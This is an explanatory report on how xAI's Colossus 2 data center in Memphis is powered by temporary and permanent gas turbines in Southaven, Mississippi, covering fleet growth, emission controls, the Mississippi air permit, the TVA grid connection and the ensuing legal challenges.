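# How xAI powers the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis

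## What is Colossus 2, and where does its power come from?

Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Elon Musk's company xAI brought it online in January 2026, in a converted warehouse just north of the Mississippi state line. The building holds hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. xAI uses it to train its chatbot, Grok, and other AI companies now rent part of the capacity. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it part of an AI division called SpaceXAI. In the prospectus for its stock market listing that June, SpaceX described itself as the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", where "coherent" means that all the chips can work together on one job.

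Large data centers normally buy their electricity from a utility, but xAI bought an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, installed rows of gas turbines there and ran power lines back across the state border. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, the public grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, and delay is expensive. The magazine quotes an estimate that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, or about $5 billion a year for one the size of Colossus 2. A very large battery backs up the turbines. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized battery units. The site did not join the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally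 owned utility that supplies the region, until the end of November 2026.

xAI had used this method once before, at Colossus 1. In 2024 it filled a vacant Electrolux factory about eight miles from Colossus 2 with GPUs and ran them partly on temporary gas turbines while the utilities built a grid connection. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* treats that site as the prototype for everything that followed.

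### One name, several buildings

The data center is at 5420 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the fullest account of the properties, describes a former logistics warehouse of just over one million square feet. The word MACROHARD is written in giant letters on the roof, so many people call the building Macrohard. By mid-2026 it held about 350,000 GPUs. xAI bought two neighboring lots along with it. One has pads for batteries, and the other has a substation, which changes the voltage of incoming power and distributes it.

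The Southaven plant, at 2875 Stanton Road, is roughly a mile away. Duke Energy once owned a gas-fired power station there. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) attribute the choice of Mississippi to politics. The turbines at Colossus 1 had drawn heavy opposition, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber had said that the new project would have no turbines in Memphis. Gas supply is another reason, because the Tulane Road building has only a small domestic gas line, according to *Colossus 1 &amp; 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. The company therefore burns the gas in Mississippi and sends electricity across the state border.

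A second data center, Macrohardrr, followed in Southaven, Mississippi. It occupies a former GXO Logistics warehouse of about 810,000 square feet at 2400 Stateline Road West, across the state-line road from the Tulane Road building. It gets power from the same turbines and, according to Measured AI, has about 200,000 GPUs. In late July 2026, Musk announced another Memphis building, Minihard, with the same GPU capacity as Macrohardrr.

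Sources use the names differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Measured AI uses "Colossus 2" for the Tulane Road building alone. Cleanview uses it for the whole complex, so its figure of roughly 550,000 GPUs includes both the Tulane Road building and Macrohardrr. According to Hoodline (2026), SpaceX's prospectus also uses "COLOSSUS II" for both Tulane Road and the Southaven site. "Colossus 3" is even more confusing because Measured AI uses it for Macrohardrr, while Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) applies it to a data center that SpaceX plans in Cochise County, Arizona.

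Measured AI puts the computing equipment at about 450 megawatts in the Tulane Road building and 250 megawatts in Macrohardrr. The Southaven turbines feed both buildings, so comparing the turbines' output with the Tulane Road building alone leaves out more than a third of the computing equipment they power.

### Owners, utilities and regulators

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on February 2, 2026, and now owns the whole complex through subsidiaries. The AI arm's name may be changing again. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reported that Musk said in October he would make the change because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Some local newspaper stories already use the new name.

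MZX Tech LLC is the subsidiary that appears most often in official documents. It owns the Southaven plant and Macrohardrr and deals with the Mississippi air regulator. Sources differ on who owns the land under Colossus 2. Measured AI names a sister company, CTC Property LLC, as the buyer in 2025. Voltgrid News, citing an August 2026 story in the Memphis *Commercial Appeal*, names MZX Tech as the owner of 186 acres on Tulane Road. A transfer between the two companies would explain the difference, which matters little in practice because both belong to SpaceX.

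xAI arranged to rent some of the turbines from Stateline Power, a joint venture between the rental firm Solaris Energy Infrastructure (50.1%) and xAI (49.9%). In April 2026, SpaceX also agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion.

Two public utilities serve Memphis. TVA generates electricity and carries it over long distances. TVA (2026) describes itself as the nation's largest public power supplier, reaching about 10 million people in seven states, and it is funded by electricity sales, with no annual money from Congress. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which the city owns, buys power from TVA and delivers it to about 440,000 electric customers. It also supplies the city's water.

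At Colossus 1, TVA sells power to MLGW, which sells it to the data center. TVA's board has to approve any firm supply above 100 megawatts, but it has limited freedom to refuse. When MLGW asked for power for Colossus 1 in 2024, TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, said TVA had "an obligation to serve" and could only set conditions, as LPM (2024) reported.

MLGW supplied Colossus 2's Tulane Road site with only about half a megawatt, for general purposes, and said it was not powering the supercomputer. MZX Tech buys the new grid supply directly from TVA, bypassing MLGW.

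Which agency regulates the air pollution depends on where the fuel is burned. The Shelby County Health Department in Tennessee was responsible for Colossus 1, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) is responsible for the Southaven plant. In July 2025, MDEQ let the company run temporary, trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without air permits. In March 2026, it issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines meant to replace them. Opponents are fighting both decisions.

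### What "a gigawatt" measures

Power is the rate at which equipment produces or uses electricity. The usual units at this scale are the megawatt (MW) and the gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. A gigawatt is enough for roughly 800,000 homes, according to Scientific American. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws one gigawatt steadily for a day uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

A turbine can run for as long as it has gas, so its power in megawatts is usually enough to describe it. Describing a battery also requires its storage capacity in megawatt-hours. Measured AI lists one Megapack model at roughly 2 MW of power and a little over 3.9 megawatt-hours of storage, so it can run at full output for about two hours. A "one-gigawatt battery" might last ten minutes or ten hours at full output, depending on how much energy it stores.

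A generator's nameplate capacity is the output the manufacturer says it can reach under standard conditions. Real output is often lower. Hot air is thinner than cool air, so a gas turbine takes in less air by weight and produces less power on a summer afternoon, which is also when a data center's cooling equipment works hardest. Operators also have to take turbines out of service for maintenance, and careful operators keep a few in reserve in case others fail.

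There is a similar gap on the demand side. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment draws. The facility load adds the cooling, the lighting and the losses in transformers and cables. Engineers express the relation between them as power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility load ÷ IT load

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that every watt reached a computer. At 1.25, each 100 MW of computing needs another 25 MW for everything else.

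So "a gigawatt" can mean three quite different amounts of power. Suppose a data center has a PUE of 1.25 and its turbines can deliver 80% of their nameplate capacity on a hot day. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from Memphis.

| If "a gigawatt" refers to | IT load | Facility load | Nameplate capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the computers | 1,000 MW | 1,250 MW | about 1,560 MW |
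| the whole facility | 800 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,250 MW |
| the generators' rating | 640 MW | 800 MW | 1,000 MW |

The data center in the top row has more than 1.5 times as much computing capacity as the one in the bottom row, but a company could call either one a gigawatt data center in a press release.

Published power figures for the Memphis sites measure different things. Measured AI's figure of "about 1 GW" for March 2026 is IT load and includes Colossus 1. Cleanview's figure of 1.3 GW for Colossus 2 in May is the generating capacity at Southaven. In January, xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, spoke of about 2 GW for the combined sites, but Data Center Frontier could not tell whether he meant firm plans or a long-range ambition. Whether Colossus 2 has ever run at a gigawatt therefore depends partly on which quantity is meant.

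A utility's meter marks the boundary between the public grid and a customer's own wiring, and power that the customer generates on its own side is called "behind the meter". The Southaven turbines count as behind the meter, even though they are in a different state from the Tulane Road building, because the company's private lines connect the two and the power never enters the public grid.

A private power system spares a developer the wait for a grid connection, but it lacks the backup of a public grid, where other power plants make up the difference when one fails. The company's own turbines and batteries have to match the computers' demand from second to second. The TVA connection gives Colossus 2 an outside supply for the first time, though Voltgrid News expects it to work alongside the turbines rather than replace them.

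### Chronology

- **February 26, 2025:** xAI buys the Tulane Road warehouse and two adjacent sites for $79.9 million, according to Measured AI. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the purchase to March 7.
- **July 16, 2025:** MZX Tech acquires the former Duke Energy site in Southaven.
- **July 29, 2025:** MDEQ informs the company that trailer-mounted turbines need no air permit if they stay less than twelve months. The first ones arrive within weeks.
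- **December 19, 2025:** MZX Tech acquires the warehouse that becomes Macrohardrr. Mississippi announces the project three weeks later, as an investment of more than $20 billion.
- **January 2026:** Colossus 2 comes online with a first group of about 110,000 GPUs.
- **February 2, 2026:** SpaceX completes its acquisition of xAI.
- **March 11, 2026:** MDEQ issues the air permit for the 41 permanent turbines, with a combined capacity of about 1.2 GW.
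- **April 2026:** The civil rights organization NAACP sues over the temporary turbines, which it regards as an unpermitted power plant.
- **July 30, 2026:** With the first twelve-month limits about to expire, a Mississippi commission agrees that 13 temporary turbines may run until the end of the year, and sets a timetable for retiring the rest.
- **August 20, 2026:** TVA's board approves a "Load Greater than 100 megawatts". TVA's announcement names no customer; the *Commercial Appeal* identifies it as MZX Tech.
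- **November 29, 2026:** Musk posts that Colossus 2 is being connected to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts, for almost a gigawatt of additional power.
- **November 30, 2026:** The company and TVA are "officially linked", according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*.

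## How did temporary gas turbines power Colossus 2?

xAI fitted out the Tulane Road building much faster than utilities usually arrange a large grid connection. By August 22, 2025, less than six months after the purchase, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers there, enough to remove the heat from about 200 MW of equipment. By their estimate, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get as far. Grid connections take longer still. Cleanview puts the wait at five years or more in markets such as Virginia, and Musk's team had heard from utilities that even the first Colossus cluster would take years.

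In May 2025, according to Cleanview, the Memphis utility MLGW was still studying how to supply Colossus 2 with anywhere from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and xAI had not yet submitted a final request. The utilities were therefore not responsible for all of the delay. The grid connection came at the end of November 2026, about ten months after the first GPUs began running.

Leaving the 450 MW of computing equipment at Tulane Road idle for ten months would have cost roughly $4 billion, based on Cleanview's estimate of $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. That is an upper limit, because xAI filled the building gradually. The figure also assumes paying customers, and xAI had few in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that September that the company had no meaningful external revenue, and that most of its reported income was money transferred from X, Musk's social network. At that stage,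 xAI was hurrying mainly to train better models before its competitors did.

### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Grok, became a customer in May 2026. Under agreements described in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing prospectus, Anthropic would rent about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

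That is $15 billion a year. If the rented GPUs draw as much power as those at Tulane Road, they need about 420 MW, so Anthropic pays around $36 million a year per megawatt. This figure is rough because Colossus 1 has older chips, but it is three times Cleanview's estimate. Bavto (2026) reports that new cloud contracts at the two sites brought in $1.6 billion in the June quarter, while the Anthropic capacity was still ramping up.

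The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October listing documents, which put its spending at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other.

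The first turbines reached Southaven nine months before the contract, so the contract can't be why xAI chose turbines in the first place. But by mid-2026, a shutdown would have cost about $41 million a day at the contract's original rate. When the NAACP asked a court that May to stop the turbines, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview.

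### From gas to GPU

A gas turbine of this kind is essentially a jet engine that turns a shaft instead of pushing an airplane. For most of the Southaven machines the resemblance is literal. GE Vernova's TM2500 descends from the engine of the DC-10 airliner, and Mitsubishi's FT8 from that of the Boeing 727. The energy passes through these steps:

1. A compressor, made of rows of spinning blades, draws in filtered outside air and squeezes it to roughly 15 to 25 times atmospheric pressure.
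2. In the combustor, natural gas burns continuously in the compressed air and heats it to well over 1,000 °C.
3. The hot gas expands through the turbine, a second set of blades, and spins it. Half or more of the turbine's power goes straight back along the shaft to drive the compressor.
4. The remaining power turns a generator, in which a rotating magnet produces alternating current in coils of wire, typically at about 13,800 volts.
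5. A transformer can raise the voltage. The same power at a higher voltage needs less current, and the heat lost in a cable depends on the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter.
6. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity across the state border. "Medium voltage" usually means up to a few tens of thousands of volts, far less than a long-distance transmission line, but the trip is only about a mile.
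7. At the data center, more transformers bring the voltage down to a few hundred volts. Power supplies in the computer racks convert the alternating current to direct current, and small converters beside each GPU reduce it to about one volt.

All the generators feed the same private network, so they have to turn in step, at 60 cycles a second. A controller brings each new machine to the right speed and timing before connecting it. Dozens of small turbines need a lot of maintenance, but using them limits how much power is lost when one fails. A 30 MW unit is less than 2% of the capacity of the fleet at Southaven in July 2026.

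### Simple cycle and combined cycle

The temporary turbines are all simple-cycle machines, which release their exhaust into the air at around 500 °C. Turbines of this size typically convert 35% to 40% of the energy in the gas into electricity. Modern combined-cycle plants convert 55% to just over 60%, because they use the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine.

According to Scientific American, a simple-cycle fleet burns about 50% more gas than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same electricity. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, told the magazine that this "quick and dirty approach" burns more gas and causes more pollution than necessary.

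For the company, however, fuel savings matter less than avoiding delay. A combined-cycle plant's boilers and steam turbines take years to build, whereas a TM2500 arrives on trailers. Suppose the company needs a steady gigawatt and pays $4 per million British thermal units for gas, a round figure for illustration. At 37% efficiency, the gas would cost somewhat more than $300 million a year, and a combined-cycle plant would save a little over $100 million of that. Cleanview estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing earns close to $1 billion a month, so a one-month delay would lose about as much revenue as the combined-cycle plant would save on gas in eight years.

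### The fleet in July 2026

The best description of the fleet is an inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), the July 30 agreement that set dates for retiring the turbines. MZX Tech supplied the details of each machine. There were 69, and their capacities add up as follows:

| Model | Units | Nameplate capacity | Expected output | NOx control |
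|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT-130 | 14 | 231 MW | 182 MW | SCR |
| TM2500 | 34 | 915 MW | 890 MW | Demineralized water |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 21 | 630 MW | 630 MW | Demineralized water |
| Total | 69 | 1,776 MW | 1,702 MW | |

The SMT-130 is a trailer-mounted version of the Titan 130, an industrial turbine from Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines. It is the smallest of the three models, rated at 16.48 MW but expected to produce 13 MW. This is the largest gap among the three, and the order does not explain it. The TM2500s come from four product generations, with ratings from 20 to 30 MW.

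Even the "expected" total is too high for a Southaven summer. A footnote to the inventory gives the assumed weather as 59 °F and 60% humidity, the industry's standard conditions for rating turbines, but July afternoons around Memphis usually reach the low 90s.

A simplified example shows why heat reduces a gas turbine's electrical output so much. At 59 °F, the turbine section of a hypothetical unit produces 60 MW, of which the compressor uses 30 MW and the generator gets the other 30 MW. At 92 °F, air is about 6% less dense, so less of it flows through and the turbine section produces only about 56 MW. The compressor still uses about 30 MW, because warm air takes more work per pound to compress, which roughly offsets the reduced airflow. That leaves about 26 MW for the generator, about 12% less than at 59 °F.

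If the whole fleet lost 12%, its output would fall from 1,702 MW to about 1,500 MW, before allowing for machines under repair. Operators can recover some of the lost output by cooling the incoming air. Injecting water into the combustor also helps, because the steam adds to the flow through the turbine. At Southaven, though, the water is mainly used to control pollution.

### How the turbines limit nitrogen oxides

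Natural gas contains very little nitrogen, but air is mostly nitrogen, which combines with oxygen in the hottest parts of a flame to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). The reaction speeds up steeply as the temperature rises, so an operator can reduce NOx emissions by cooling the flame. The alternative is to remove NOx from the exhaust.

All 55 of the TM2500s and FT8s use the first method, water injection. Nozzles spray water into the combustor, where it evaporates and absorbs heat, lowering the flame's peak temperature. The water often weighs nearly as much as the gas. It has to be demineralized because dissolved salts would leave deposits on the blades and corrode them. On turbines like these, water injection commonly cuts NOx from well over 100 parts per million of exhaust to about 25. However, evaporating the water uses up fuel energy, and too cool a flame leaves more carbon monoxide unburned.

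The 14 SMT-130s have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which works on the exhaust. Equipment downstream of the turbine mixes ammonia into the hot gas and passes it through a honeycomb coated with a catalyst. On that surface the ammonia reacts with nitric oxide, the main component of NOx, to form nitrogen and water:

4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

A well-run SCR system removes 80% to more than 90% of the NOx that reaches it and can lower the concentration to below 5 parts per million. Operators have to control the ammonia dose carefully, because any excess escapes through the stack. These 14 units also have an oxidation catalyst, a separate layer that turns carbon monoxide and unburned organic compounds into carbon dioxide and water.

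So the more effective control covers only 13% of the fleet's nameplate capacity, probably partly because it is hard to fit on equipment that has to stay on a trailer. A catalyst housing is bulky, and many common catalysts work best at 300 to 400 °C, so a simple-cycle turbine may also need large fans to cool its exhaust first. The state did not require this control either. When MDEQ accepted the temporary turbines in July 2025, it asked only for controls "available and applicable to portable combustion turbines".

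According to the order, the SMT-130s can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit, but that claim is based on the manufacturer's specifications. The order requires MZX Tech to begin testing the actual emissions of all 14 within 60 days.

### From 18 turbines to 69

The inventory lists when each machine was added to the site, so the fleet's growth can be reconstructed and compared with the numbers that circulated at the time. A machine may have started producing power somewhat later than its listed date.

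By the end of August 2025, the site had 18 turbines rated at 405 MW in total. Nine more arrived between November 30 and January 6, 2026. No more arrived until March 24, when the company began a large expansion, less than two weeks after the state had approved the permanent plant. Over the next sixteen weeks, it tripled the site's capacity by adding 42 turbines rated at 1,200 MW in total, including six on May 2.

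xAI said in January that it was running 27 turbines, and the inventory bears that out. The company's public number then stayed at 27 while the fleet grew. MZX Tech did keep MDEQ informed, with updates "from time to time" and a full list on June 12, but the public learned of the increase mostly through journalists, satellite images and the lawsuit.

Those outside counts were generally accurate for an earlier date but out of date by the time people read them. The NAACP's April lawsuit cited 33 turbines, the inventory's total on March 25, but the total had risen to 37 by April 3. MDEQ's figure of 46 became public in May, when a WIRED story, reposted by traeai, reported 19 new turbines in two months. By the inventory, the site had gone from 45 to 51 turbines on May 2. On July 14, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, repeated a Reuters count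 based on emails between regulators and the company's consultants. By then the site had 67.

Cleanview made the most accurate estimate of the number of turbines. It estimated 59 from satellite images taken on May 13, when the inventory had 58. Its capacity estimate was less accurate, at about 1.3 GW against a nameplate total of 1.46 GW, probably because the turbine trailers look similar in satellite images.

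| Date | Turbines in the inventory | Nameplate capacity | Figure given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 18 (Cleanview, for summer 2025) |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 27 (xAI, in January) |
| May 1, 2026 | 45 | 1,081 MW | 46 (MDEQ, reported in May) |
| May 13, 2026 | 58 | 1,461 MW | 59 (Cleanview, from satellite images) |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 60 (MDEQ, in June) |
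| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW | 69 (MDEQ, in July) |

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported seven 35 MW turbines operating at Southaven, which does not match the inventory. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* converted those figures into a total of about 245 MW, and Cleanview identifies the machines as Titan 350s, a larger model from Solar Turbines. The inventory lists no Titan 350s, but it does list seven SMT-130s that had arrived by August 21, 2025, each with less than half the rated output of the reported turbines.

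Someone most likely mistook one Solar Turbines model for another. The permit for the permanent plant includes 16 Titan 350s, which makes the temporary and permanent fleets easy to confuse. Seven Titan 350s could have come and gone before MZX Tech compiled its list, but Cleanview's own count of 18 turbines for that summer is too low to allow for them. The mix-up also hid a larger error in the other direction. Eleven TM2500s were at the site by the end of that August, so the 245 MW estimate was well below the actual 405 MW.

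### Who supplied the turbines

xAI started by renting. Solaris Energy Infrastructure had moved into power rental and, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, owned about 600 MW of turbines in mid-2025, of which some 400 MW served xAI. Musk's company accounted for 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book. About 240 MW of that was for Colossus 1, and the remaining 900 MW was to belong to the two companies' joint venture, which spent $112 million on equipment in the second quarter of 2025. Solaris could not always get its own machines fast enough. Its report for that quarter mentions "selective short-term sourcing of third-party power generation capacity", which in plain words means renting turbines from other firms and passing them on.

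Some of the turbines may have come from Colossus 1. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, told Scientific American that dozens of temporary turbines disappeared from that site at about the time similar ones appeared in Mississippi.

In 2026 the company began buying turbines. According to Cleanview's account of the prospectus, SpaceX signed the $2 billion deal for mobile turbines on April 30 and expected to complete it in May. The price is less than two months of Anthropic's original fee. The timing fits the spring expansion, since 26 turbines in the inventory, with a combined rating of 735 MW, arrived after the agreement. The purchase could also have included rented turbines already on site. WIRED found no name for the seller in the prospectus, and the inventory does not list owners, so it is hard to tell which turbines SpaceX bought.

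SpaceX also committed to buy more turbines through 2029. Cleanview values the purchases agreed in the first quarter of 2026 at $925 million, while WIRED describes an $805 million deal in March. Both figures could be right if the March deal was one of several that quarter. These turbines probably won't join the temporary fleet, because MZX Tech has agreed to bring no more mobile units to Southaven after July 15, 2026. SpaceX told investors, in a prospectus passage reposted by Webull, that its growth depends partly on "the availability of gas turbines and related equipment".

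### Retirements since August

At the end of August 2026, SpaceXAI announced on X that it had "successfully powered down" 11 turbines and would remove the other temporary units over the next year (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The number matches the inventory's retirement schedule, which required 11 TM2500s to stop between August 18 and 28. They were the site's first TM2500s, with a combined rating of 290 MW. Without them, the temporary fleet has 58 machines and a nameplate capacity of 1,486 MW.

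The next retirements are due in December, when two TM2500s must stop by the 17th and all 14 SMT-130s by the 31st. The state had allowed 13 of the SMT-130s to stay beyond their original twelve months because construction of the permanent plant was running late. The 42 turbines that arrived in the spring and summer of 2026 must stop by dates between March 23 and July 14, 2027. These 42 turbines all rely on water injection, so from January the temporary fleet will have no SCR.

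## What is the permanent gas plant, and what does its permit allow?

A permanent power plant is supposed to replace the temporary turbines at Southaven. On March 10, 2026, the Mississippi Environmental Quality Permit Board voted to let MZX Tech build 41 gas turbines on the same site, and issued the permit the next day. The company plans to rely on them for the long term. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* quotes the company's public pledge from about the same time to develop 1.2 GW as its supercomputer's "primary source" of power, and to do the same for every additional data center.

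### The 41 turbines

The plant combines three models. Cleanview gives these numbers and ratings:

| Model | Units | Rating per unit | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280.5 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| Total | 41 | | 1,240.5 MW |

Most public statements round the total down to 1.2 GW.

The Titan 130 is the fixed version of the SMT-130 in the temporary fleet. ProEnergy, a Missouri company, builds the PE6000 around the cores of used airliner engines. The eight PE6000s make up a fifth of the plant's turbines but almost a third of its capacity.

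The permanent plant will be smaller than the temporary fleet it replaces at Southaven, which peaked in July 2026 at 69 turbines with a nameplate capacity of 1,776 MW. Unless xAI gets permission for more, the site will have about 30% less gas-fired capacity than that once the last temporary turbine stops in July 2027.

### What a PSD permit requires

Where a region's air meets national standards, the Clean Air Act requires anyone building a large new source of pollution to get a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, which is meant to keep clean air from getting much worse. A simple-cycle gas plant needs one if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year.

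Regulators start from the plant's potential to emit, which is what it would release if it ran at full output all year. Pollution controls and limits on operating hours lower that figure only if regulators can enforce them, so a company can't avoid the permit just by saying it expects to run its turbines less.

An applicant first has to show that the plant will use the best available control technology (BACT). Despite its name, BACT is an emission limit for each pollutant, and the company can usually choose how to meet it. Regulators normally rank the controls that could work by how much pollution they remove. They start with the most effective and move down the list only if it is technically impractical or its cost, energy use or environmental side effects are too great. Turbine models respond differently to the same controls, so one plant can have a different limit for each model.

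The applicant also has to model the plant's effect on the surrounding air. Its consultants enter the stack height, exhaust temperature and speed, emission rates and several years of weather records into a computer model, which estimates pollutant concentrations at thousands of points on the ground. They then add existing pollution, including emissions from other large sources nearby. The total has to stay below the national standards, and the new plant may use only a limited share of the margin between existing pollution and those standards.

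Finally, the state has to publish its proposed decision, take comments and offer a public hearing. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) tells data center developers that a new stationary source generally needs its air permit before construction starts.

MZX Tech could not take over the old Duke Energy plant's operating permit because the state had revoked it in November 2010. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's online file for the address, *MZX Tech LLC*, goes back to 2000 and lists several later owners.

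### How much the plant could emit

According to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*, the company estimated in its application that the plant could release more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and over 1,300 tons of other pollutants a year. That would make it one of the largest fossil fuel power plants in Mississippi.

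512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven* quotes a Daily Memphian report that, based on the company's air modeling, the long-term plant could emit about 423.4 tons of NOx, enough to make it the second-largest polluter in DeSoto County. That amount is well above the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit.

These are estimates of what the plant could release in a year, not the permit's limits. Limits for gas turbines usually apply to the concentration of a pollutant in the exhaust or to the pounds released per hour, so that an inspector can catch a single badly performing turbine. In their July 2026 agreement, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality and MZX Tech say the permit imposes "the most stringent emission limitations applicable" to turbines of this kind, though both had reasons to describe it favorably.

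The annual figures do make it possible to check how clean the turbines would have to be. Burning enough natural gas to release a million British thermal units (MMBtu) of heat produces about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide. Six million tons therefore corresponds to about 103 million MMBtu of gas a year:

6,000,000 tons × 2,000 pounds per ton ÷ 117 pounds per MMBtu ≈ 103 million MMBtu

Turbines totaling 1,240 MW would generate about 10.9 million megawatt-hours if they ran at full output all year. Generating that much electricity from 103 million MMBtu of fuel requires an efficiency of about 36%, which is typical of simple-cycle turbines. So the greenhouse gas figure appears to be based on all 41 turbines being simple-cycle and running at full output all year.

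For the same amount of fuel, 423 tons of NOx is an average of a little over 2 parts per million in the exhaust. With water injection alone, at about 25 parts per million, the plant would emit roughly 4,700 tons a year. The modeled 423 tons is therefore believable only if the whole plant has SCR, or something equally effective, and keeps it working well. This calculation assumes that the NOx and greenhouse gas estimates cover the same turbines.

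SCR doesn't reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The air modeling doesn't limit them either, because the United States has no national air-quality standard for carbon dioxide. A plant can be very clean by PSD permit standards and still emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases.

### How Mississippi approved it

The permit took about seven months. On December 22, 2025, Jeffrey Bland of MDEQ's permits division sent a first draft of the agency's preliminary determination to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. MDEQ opened the public comment period on January 16, 2026.

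Hundreds of people came to a public hearing on February 17 and denounced the project, Floodlight reports. One of them, Chestela Farmer, who lives less than half a mile from the plant, told reporters that she had not expected to have to fight for clean air after 23 years there, according to the Tri-State Defender.

In its written comments, the NAACP (2026) objected that the draft ignored the 27 temporary turbines then on the site. MDEQ had neither counted their emissions nor required the best available controls for them. The NAACP also argued that the draft underestimated emissions of particulates and formaldehyde. It wanted the state to stop the temporary turbines, withdraw the draft and start again with an application that covered every turbine on the property.

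The point about the temporary turbines has become more important since the NAACP wrote its letter, because MZX Tech has brought in another 42 temporary turbines, and some of them may run until July 2027. Their operation overlaps with the permanent plant's, so modeling the plant's 41 turbines alone can't show what people nearby breathe while both sets are running. Modeling them alone would have been reasonable if the temporary turbines had left before the permanent plant started.

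The Permit Board took its final vote on March 10 in Jackson, nearly three hours' drive from Southaven. MDEQ had announced the meeting by email five days earlier. March 10 was an election day, and the NAACP (2026) protested against the date. At the meeting, company representatives described their emission controls and said the turbines would meet air-quality standards. MDEQ and EPA officials said the modeling showed the same, according to DeSoto County News. Floodlight found that no community member spoke in favor of the permit. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative from Memphis, asked the board for "not just your consideration, but your care" (Mississippi Free Press, *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*, 2026). All seven members voted for the permit.

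Opponents say the state had already decided to grant the permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center obtained emails in which officials discussed a "rush" to finish it. The center also says MDEQ officials later admitted basing the timetable on the company's schedule. Seven months is not suspicious in itself, since the Clean Air Act requires regulators to decide on a complete application within a year. The end of the process is harder to defend because, according to the law center, board members received a 1,600-page document setting out the public's objections only days before they voted. It is hard to see how they could have studied it properly.

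### The appeal

On April 9, 2026, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition. The NAACP (2026) set out the main arguments in a press release.

The groups say the company's air modeling was badly flawed and that it minimized or ignored pollution from the plant and other nearby sources. They also complain that MDEQ relied largely on the company's modeling. This complaint is weaker, because applicants for PSD permits normally supply the modeling and the state is supposed to check it. If the company did leave out nearby sources, that would be a serious error, because the test depends on total pollution in the air.

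Their other main argument is about offsets, which MDEQ did not require at Southaven. Offsets are cuts in emissions that a new polluter obtains from existing ones. A large new source must obtain them in areas that the EPA has formally classed as violating the ozone standard. In the mildest class of such areas, the ratio is 1.1 to 1, so a plant emitting 423 tons of NOx would need other polluters to cut about 466 tons.

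NOx helps form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and the groups say that the Memphis area, including Southaven, is failing the federal standard. But an area's official classification can lag behind its air monitor readings by years, and MDEQ handled the plant under the rules for places that officially meet the standard. The groups reply that Mississippi's rules required offsets anyway. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) calls them "a key provision" missing from the permit. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the state's rules apply based on the official classification or on actual air quality.

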